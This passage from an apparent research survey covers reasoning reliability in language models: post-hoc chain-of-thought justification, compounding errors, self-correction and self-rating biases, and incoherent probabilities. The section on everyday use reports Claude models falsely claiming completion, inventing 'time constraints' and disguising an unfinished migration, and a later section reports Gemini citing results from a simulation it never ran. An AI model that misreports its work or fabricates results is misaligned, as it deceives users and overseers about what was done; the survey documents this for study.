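The reasoning may also stop influencing the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 40 tasks. They cut its reasoning short at each point and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training. On tasks where the reasoning ended up mattering little, a model trained to answer immediately improved about as much. The reasoning reliably came to matter more only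 on tasks where accuracy rose by over 50 points. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be mere justification when the model can do the task without it.

Howe and Carroll's choice tasks are of that sort, since picking the safe option takes no long calculation. Rewarding safe choices also rewarded whatever the model had written in favour of safety, such as remarks about comfort and certainty. The opposing principles did not appear during training, so weighing them fairly never earned a reward. When the prompt later required a comment on each principle, the easiest continuation for a model already heading for the safe option was to write that the principle supported it. This explanation fits the results, but it is an inference from how the training works. Howe and Carroll ask whether tasks that can't be solved without reasoning would produce less of the slant.

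Their training data was also unrealistically one-sided, because every example rewarded the behaviour that the principles later opposed. They doubt that a leading company would train a model that way, and leave open what would happen if only 5% of the examples rewarded that behaviour.

### Excuses in everyday use

Reports from people who use leading models suggest that something similar happens outside the laboratory, though these are observations rather than experiments. In April 2026, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described one researcher's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Newer models have since been released.

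On large tasks, Opus 4.5 often stopped early and reported that it had finished. The researcher told it to have a second AI check its work. When the checker pointed out missing parts, the model replied that it had "time constraints", although there were none, or that the missing parts were future work. In one case, the researcher asked it to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and described this as an "additive approach" that kept everything compatible. When asked directly whether it had made the change, it said no. Opus 4.6 was less likely to leave tasks badly incomplete, but the researcher saw it cheat more, possibly because the tasks had become harder.

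The researcher suspects that training on hard-to-check work rewarded the models for convincing reports of success, which would be the same mechanism as in Howe and Carroll's experiment. But nobody tested this by varying the training, and a model can also produce an excuse because it is confused or running short of space for its working text. When questioned, Opus 4.5 once agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. The researcher gives this little weight, because the model probably has no better access to its own motives than another AI reading the same transcript.

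The researcher also uses the models in an unusual way, running them unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and expects these problems to be rarer in ordinary programming. The researcher gives a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, but expects similar problems to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what makes a good answer.

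## Errors carried forward in long reasoning and self-review

Long tasks give a model more chances to make an ordinary mistake, and later steps can build on it. The damage depends on whether the model detects and corrects the mistake. Models often fail to correct a mistake in their own text that they would correct in someone else's.

### The compounding argument

Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With 500 steps, it is below 1%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write text piece by piece).

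Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the argument around and ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to s. If each step is right with probability p, the answer is roughly:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, a task of about 69 steps has a 50% chance of success. With 99.9% accuracy, the task can have about 693 steps for the same chance, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the manageable task ten times as long.

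The formula assumes that the model never repairs a mistake and that each step fails independently at the same rate. If the model repairs half of its mistakes, the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.61 to 0.78. Dropping independence can change the result even more. Suppose a model misreads the instructions in 1% of runs, gets all 50 steps wrong in those runs, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its average step accuracy is still 99%, but 99% of its runs succeed rather than 61%.

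Sinha and colleagues tested whether models stay equally accurate at every step. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

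The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It only starts after the first mistake, so it helps explain why a run that has gone wrong keeps going wrong, but not why so few runs reached turn 15 without a mistake. It might also contribute to the increase in variance that Hägele and colleagues observed in longer reasoning.

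Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that answered without reasoning. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. That implies about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps under the simple formula.

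### Long tasks as a test

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives horizons ranging from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the Opus estimate has an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer set of tasks.

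These results rule out the most pessimistic version of the argument. If each minute of human work were one step, and a model got 99% of steps right and never repaired a mistake, it would complete a 12-hour task less than once in 1,000 attempts. Models that complete such tasks half the time must make far fewer mistakes or repair most of them.

Comparing shorter tasks with longer ones tests the argument without assuming an error rate. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the estimated rate was 35%. The gap is larger in METR's results for Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's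 Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. At a constant failure rate, it would succeed half the time on tasks of about 84 minutes, but METR estimated that it did so on tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes.

Both comparisons are rough, and The Decoder notes that the METR test covered only 14 samples. Still, success seems to fall more slowly with length than the simple argument predicts. Repairs could explain this, but so could differences between tasks. If a model fails half the tasks regardless of length and nearly always completes the rest, its success rate will stay near 50% as tasks get longer.

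In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that real work is messier. OpenAI's figures support this, since its agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. But his objection is about how often agents succeed in real work, and even there success fell more slowly as tasks got longer than it would have with a constant failure rate.

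### Mistakes inserted into a chain of thought

Researchers can't tell from success rates what happened to any one mistake, so they insert a mistake into a chain of thought and let the model continue from there.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, for example by changing a number or adding a confident claim that a wrong option was right. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model finish. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

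| Model | School mathematics | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, mistakes reached the answer more often on tasks that were harder for the model. On school mathematics, Gemma usually gave the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so the written steps had little influence on its answer. With the DeepSeek model, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, far fewer mistakes reached the answer on the two harder tests.

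Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the mathematics problems and added false statements to the other tests, so they also tried the reverse with Gemma. False statements in school mathematics produced a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time. In a harder arithmetic test, altered numbers produced a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for false statements. Difficulty therefore mattered for both kinds of mistake. The size of the change to the number made little difference.

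The gap between easy and hard tasks is probably smaller than the table suggests. When people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations, the mistake had led to a wrong answer in none of the school mathematics cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the puzzles, compared with 44% under automatic grading of the same puzzles. Any disturbance might also make a model change an answer it was barely getting right. But continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted text than those that ignored it, which suggests that the models were often following the mistake.

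Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared more kinds of flaw and a wider range of models. They gave 13 models partial solutions to school mathematics problems, with and without a flaw, using 100 problems for each kind. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Flaw in the partial solution | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
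| Wrong calculation | −18.0 | −58 | −7 | +1 |
| Changed unit, such as minutes to seconds | −8.6 | −33 | −8 | −2 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | 0 | +1 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | −0.4 | −6 | 0 | +1 |

Larger models resisted wrong calculations much better than smaller ones. When a partial solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and gave the wrong answer. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called a wrong sum a typo and recalculated it. With only 100 problems, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Changing the units is also a doubtful test of error correction, because the converted quantities were still correct and many questions did not specify a unit for the answer.

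A false statement can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't repeat it. In one problem, a person adds five squats to their routine each day. After reading that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B answered 60 instead of 45. It didn't use the false sum, but it treated the daily increase as itself growing by five.

### Early and late mistakes

Studies disagree on whether a mistake does more damage early in the reasoning, where more later steps can build on it. Jia and Mu found that 33.5% of mistakes inserted a quarter of the way through Gemma's reasoning reached the answer, compared with 27.4% at the midpoint and 22.5% at three quarters. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found the opposite pattern with Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics. A wrong number in the second step lowered accuracy by 14.64%, while one in the last of four steps lowered it by 51.69%.

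The two results may differ because a solution's last step often states the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) paired sound or corrupted reasoning with a right or wrong final answer line. When the reasoning was corrupted but the answer line was right, a 3-billion-parameter model was still 95% accurate and an 8-billion-parameter model 98.7%. Making the answer line wrong lowered accuracy by 56 to 94 points, while corrupting the reasoning lowered it by 1 to 5, so the models were mostly copying the stated answer. When the text did not end with an answer, corruption near the beginning mattered more.

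This would explain the result for Qwen2.5, since a wrong number in the last step may be a wrong answer that the model copies. It may also apply to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), which found that reasoning models are especially vulnerable to a slightly altered first step. That first step contained all the reasoning needed to solve the problem, and the altered number was the answer.

Short tests can also miss carried-over errors, because an error in the last step has no later steps to affect. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B made seven errors on four-step chains of tool use. Six came at the last step, so the model's errors did not seem to carry over. On six-step chains, its earlier errors clearly caused later ones.

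### Correcting one's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model is less likely to correct an error in its own text by placing an identical error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. For example, a model usually corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same sentence appears as its own answer, it may stop without correcting it.

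Tsui tested 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length. The errors ranged from trivial ones to faulty mathematical solutions that language models had written. He measured what he calls the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%. The models could correct the same errors in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

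Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however". The typical answer in the usual collections of example answers contained none, while answers written by reasoning models typically contained 30 to 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's.

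Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. But every answer in these tests contained an error, so they don't show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer. Asking a model to review its work carries the same risk. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its review fixes 30% of the wrong answers but changes 10% of the right ones to wrong ones. It gains 6 percentage points and loses 8, so accuracy falls to 78%. Jia and Mu cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that such reviews don't work reliably without outside feedback.

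When Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest. Natural mistakes are harder to catch than inserted ones because the model has already failed to avoid them. So the 64.5% is also not the share of everyday mistakes that a model could repair.

### Rating one's own work

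Even when a model isn't asked to correct its work, it may have to judge whether the work is good enough. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software repairs and rate them for correctness, and used automatic tests to determine which repairs worked. The models rated each repair either in the conversation where they had written it or in a new one where the user presented it.

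When the model rated repairs in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working repair had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its repair in its next reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in the same reply. The ratings of failing repairs rose more than those of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

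Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias appeared when the code was part of the model's own earlier output, and it was strongest when the model had actually written it. This fits Tsui's results, which came from changing only where the error appeared in the conversation. However, more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias in the related task of rating security risks. A model that has learned to correct itself while working may still be too generous when asked to score its own work.

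Self-preference is a related bias in which a judge picks its own answer over another model's. It is easy to overestimate because, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, a model that writes better answers than other models should give itself higher scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments of their quality.

Even that doesn't separate favouritism from poor judgment, because a model is likely to judge badly on questions that it got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and measured again. Only the difference counts as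 self-preference:

| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. Some of the larger models still clearly favoured their own answers, but about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

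For self-review, the first column matters more than the second. If Qwen2.5 approves its own wrong answer because the question is hard for it, the mistake goes uncorrected, just as it would if the model favoured its own writing. Using another model as the reviewer would remove the favouritism but not any errors the two models share.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reasoner can also become overconfident by treating its own earlier conclusion as fresh evidence. Suppose an AI agent has a credence of 50% that a supplier will deliver late. It then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the delivery will be late as if it will be on time. This factor of 3 is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

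1 × 3 = 3, or a credence of 3/4 = 75%

The agent writes in its notes that the supplier looks unreliable. Later it reads the note alongside the report and treats the two as separate warnings:

1 × 3 × 3 = 9, or a credence of 9/10 = 90%

If it updates its notes and does this again, its credence rises to 96%, then to 99%, although it has learned nothing since the first report.

The note adds no evidence beyond the report because the agent based the note on it. Given the report, the agent would have written the same note whether or not the delivery was going to be late, so the note's likelihood ratio is 1. If the agent no longer has the report, it can use the note instead, but it should still count the evidence only once.

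Double counting is a systematic error. Among many deliveries with the same starting credence and the same kind of report, 75% would be late, but the agent would say 90% every time. The error moves credence too far in the direction of the evidence, so a report with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 would lower credence to 10% instead of 25%.

Self-conditioning is similar in that earlier output influences later answers. But Sinha and colleagues measured wrong sums rather than credences, so their experiment doesn't show how often language models double count evidence.

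Rereading the report is useful if the agent might have misread it the first time. If the second reading matches the first, a misreading is less likely, which can justify raising the agent's confidence, but not above the 75% that the report supports when read correctly.

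## Inconsistent beliefs that guarantee a loss

An AI agent that counts one report twice might give a late delivery a credence of 90% when the right figure is 75%. Its credences can still be coherent, provided it gives an on-time delivery 10%. To profit from this mistake, a bettor would have to know the right figure. The bettor could then sell the agent contracts that pay $1 if the delivery is late, charging $0.90 for each and paying out $0.75 on average. Incoherent credences are easier to exploit, because a bettor who notices the incoherence can make a certain profit without knowing anything about deliveries.

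### A Dutch book in numbers

Suppose a reasoner treats credences as prices. If it gives an event a credence of 0.6, it will buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and nothing otherwise, for $0.60. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of a reasoner with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, where exactly one of the two must happen. A bettor sells it both contracts:

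| What happens | Reasoner pays | Reasoner receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.10 | $1.00 | −$0.10 |
| B | $1.10 | $1.00 | −$0.10 |

A set of bets like this is a Dutch book. If the credences had added up to 0.9, the bettor would have bought both contracts for $0.90 and collected $1.

Real models make this mistake. Qwen 2.5 32B gave a 60% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In a separate conversation, it gave a 50% chance that a non-Democrat would win.

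The conjunction fallacy also allows a Dutch book. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.2 that she is a feminist bank teller. A bettor buys a contract from them for $0.10 that pays $1 if Linda is a bank teller, and sells them a contract for $0.20 that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, both contracts pay and the payouts cancel out. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, only the bettor's contract pays. If she is not a bank teller, neither pays. The bettor therefore gains at least $0.10 in every case.

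### The theorem and its converse

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that incoherent credences always allow a Dutch book. The converse also holds, so nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent credences.

The converse is easier to prove. If the credences fit some probability distribution, every bet priced at those credences has an average gain of zero under that distribution. Any combination of these bets also averages zero, so it can't lose in every case.

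*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) proves the theorem by calculating the bettor's largest guaranteed profit. When the payouts of all the contracts traded add up to $1, this profit equals the distance from the reasoner's credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest change to any single credence. In the example, the nearest coherent credences are 0.55 and 0.45, so the distance is 0.05. The reasoner pays $0.55 for half a contract on each event and gets back $0.50, which gives the bettor $0.05. The distance is greater than zero whenever the credences are incoherent, so the bettor can always guarantee a profit.

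Coherence protects a reasoner only against a certain loss. A coherent reasoner can still lose money on average, as in the delivery example.

### Circular preferences

Inconsistent preferences can cost a reasoner money in a similar way. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to the option it prefers. It starts with C and pays $1 to exchange it for B, then $1 to exchange B for A, then $1 to exchange A for C. It now has C again and is $3 poorer, and a trader can repeat this cycle, which is called a money pump. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing AI systems that make decisions for circular preferences of this kind.

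An agent that foresees the cycle can refuse to trade, but it has to turn down a swap it prefers at the price offered. It also has to remember its earlier trades. An AI agent that handles each trade in a new conversation may find every trade attractive.

### Declining the bets

A reasoner can also escape a Dutch book by refusing to bet. The argument assumes that the reasoner will buy and sell at the same price, which few people would do when they are unsure. Someone might buy a contract on A only for $0.50 or less and sell one only for $0.65 or more. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a result by the statistician Peter Walley that such price ranges avoid a certain loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits inside all of them. A range of 0.50 to 0.65 for A and 0.40 to 0.55 for B is safe, because 0.55 and 0.45 fit. Raising the lower ends to 0.58 and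 0.48 exposes the reasoner to a certain loss, because the reasoner would then pay $1.06 for both contracts.

Refusing explicit bets doesn't prevent the loss if ordinary decisions have the same structure. Suppose exactly one of A and B will happen, and a company has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B. It can spend $0.58 on a precaution that saves $1 if A happens, and $0.48 on another that saves $1 if B happens. Both look worthwhile, so the company spends $1.06 to save $1, even though no one is betting against it.

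Incoherent credences are also less accurate than they need to be. For any incoherent set, there is a coherent set with a better total Brier score whatever happens:

| What happens | Brier score for 0.6 and 0.5 | Brier score for 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| B | 0.610 | 0.605 |

Lower scores are better, so the coherent pair does better by 0.005 in both cases. This argument doesn't require anyone to bet. But the improvement is small, and it applies to the total score. If A happens, lowering the credence in A from 0.6 to 0.55 makes the forecast for A worse.

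Language models may also state probabilities that have little to do with how they act. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, what action to take. If the stated probability reflected all the relevant information a model was using, also knowing its action would not help predict whether the patient had the condition. Knowing the action did help, so the models had relevant information that their stated probabilities left out. For the strongest models, however, the improvement in prediction was small, so their stated probabilities are a reasonable, though imperfect, guide to the odds they act on, at least in these simplified medical tasks.

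### Logical induction

No reasoner with limited time can be fully coherent. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to every other digit of π, so the reasoner would have to know them all, including those it hasn't had time to calculate.

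Checking credences for coherence is also hard when the claims are combinations of simpler ones. Dragonevskiy notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of claims grows.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker requirement. Every day, a reasoner publishes a price for each sentence in a formal language, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Traders are computer programs that use the price history to decide what to buy and sell, and the reasoner must trade with them at its published prices.

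A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains have no upper limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues measure both by valuing the trader's holdings, at each point, in every scenario that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

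Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader risks at most $4.50, the cost of nine shares. From then on, it gains another $0.50 every day, so it exploits the reasoner.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable, but neither φ nor ψ is. The trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the shares together are worth at least $10 in every remaining scenario.

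Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by describing an algorithm for one. For any single trader, there are prices at which it can't profit. The algorithm therefore combines the traders' orders into those of one large trader, adding more traders each day, and looks for prices at which the large trader can't profit.

This works only if traders adjust their trades gradually as prices change. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below $0.50. A trader that bought below $0.50 and sold at $0.50 or above would profit at any price. If it must change gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

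#### What the criterion guarantees

The reasoner's prices must eventually settle. If a price moved between $0.40 and $0.60 forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The prices must also become coherent in the limit, because any lasting conflict between them would allow a similar profit.

A logical inductor also learns patterns before it has proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for a given input is to run the program, which takes longer as the inputs grow. The inductor's credence on day n that the output on input n will be 0, 1 or 2 must approach 1 as n grows, even if the run would finish only much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to assign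 a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

#### What it does not guarantee

All these results concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how long they take to hold. On any particular day, the credences may be badly incoherent, and a trader may make a finite profit. A trader that needs more computing time than the definition allows might profit without limit.

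The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select questions worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is mainly useful as a definition of good reasoning under limited time, which permits temporary incoherence but not errors that a simple strategy could exploit forever.

### How incoherent forecasts are

Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence in language models that forecast future events. They generated sets of related questions, asked each question separately and checked the answers against ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add to 1. Another is that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B).

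Their arbitrage metric is the profit that a bettor could guarantee against a market maker who starts from the model's forecasts and adjusts prices as people trade. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, it equals:

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The metric is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum that is also off by 0.1, but they score about 0.06 because the metric is stricter near 0 and 1. A graded measure avoids failing a model that outputs 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

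OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, exceeded the threshold on 58% of event-and-negation pairs from forecasting websites and 52% of pairs based on news articles. For the other rules, the rate ranged from 18% to 66%.

More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the overall arbitrage metric and the Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlations for the conditional probability rule were 0.92 and 0.71. But the correlation for the event-and-negation test was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, so not every consistency test is a useful sign of accuracy.

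Better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those of the arbitrage metric. A second consistency measure, which compares forecasts with those of a coherent forecaster whose estimates contain some sampling noise, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All of these models date from 2024, and Paleka and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for later ones.

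Researchers tried to repair forecasts by asking GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusting its answers until they were consistent with each other. This improved consistency on the rules used for the repair, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. A forecaster could pass several of the consistency tests by always answering 50%.

### Incoherence that repeats

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, and the questions covered every combination of them.

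The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On this scale, credences of 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.05. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked in a similar order on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91.

Most of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B was systematic. The model gave exactly the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the questions, so averaging the runs reduced the incoherence only a little. In one especially incoherent case, its credences for two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but its credence for the combined range was 0.8167. Someone betting against the model at these prices could buy the two separate ranges, sell the combined range, and profit whatever the outcome.

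Small changes to the prompt greatly affected how coherent the model's answers were. Irrelevant remarks, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", usually increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. Giving the model counts of how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to do the counting itself and start from the results made it much less coherent. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence.

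Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast between separate and shared conversations. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on three requirements, with ten scenarios for each:

- an event and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 1;
- a broader event must be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes;
- two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, a requirement that framing effects violate.

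When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every pairing of model and requirement had violations in more than 50% of scenarios. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 during the year and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. When the questions were asked in one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma.

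The rates of incoherence are high partly because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and the models' answers included random variation. In the test of broader and narrower events, one reversal among six questions counted as incoherence. The study therefore can't show how much of the incoherence was noise. The low rates within a conversation don't necessarily mean the estimates were good, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% can make the pair coherent by answering 65% to the opposite question.

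### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their credences correctly given new evidence. The models played Twenty Questions to identify an animal and, in a second task, used measurements to identify an invented protein. The prompt for the protein task gave the starting probabilities and the exact statistical relationship between proteins and measurements, so Bayes' rule determined the right answer.

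Without reasoning, all five models tested gave probabilities far from the correct ones after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner did when choosing its own questions or experiments. In one protein problem, Gemma narrowed four candidates to the right two but gave them probabilities of 64% and 36%. With reasoning, it gave the correct 96.7% and 3.3%. Reasoning also helped in Twenty Questions, where Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

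Reasoning was not enough for harder protein problems that have no exact formula and require a computer simulation. The table shows the probabilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in one such problem:

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
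| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

When limited to reasoning, Gemini correctly identified the need for a simulation, then reported results from one it could not run. When told not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence could have raised those probabilities above zero. With access to code, Gemini wrote and ran a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner on the hard problems overall.

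These results show that current models can do the calculation when they have the right tools. They are less informative about real research, where nobody supplies the starting probabilities or the exact meaning of each measurement.

### Why text prediction produces conflicting credences

Dragonevskiy argues that training on text can itself produce different credences in different contexts. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Of those who assert it, 80% write formally, while 80% of those who deny it write informally. The best prediction is then an 80% chance that the writer will assert the claim after a formal passage, and a 20% chance after an informal one.

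Both figures are correct predictions of text. But if someone treats them as the model's credence in the claim, a bettor can sell the model a contract for $0.80 in a formal conversation and buy it back for $0.20 in an informal one, keeping $0.60 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not help, because a better text predictor would match these figures more closely.

Using style to predict the training text is rational, since style is evidence about what a writer will say. But a user's style is usually no evidence about whether the claim is true. Dragonevskiy therefore describes the problem as a mismatch between predicting text and answering questions.

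The proof applies to a perfect text predictor, whereas chat models go through further training. Dragonevskiy tested four small chat models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. He asked them about facts, such as capitals and mountain heights, and about invented objects. Before the experiment, he decided to abandon the project if typical incoherence within one question format was below 0.05, the score for credences of 0.6 and 0.5. All four models scored below that threshold, with medians from 0 to 0.024.

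He found larger conflicts between formats in the more detailed results. A bettor who compared answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian with answers to true-or-false questions in English could make an average profit of 0.151 against the smallest Qwen model and 0.064 against the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals, but its median score was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths.

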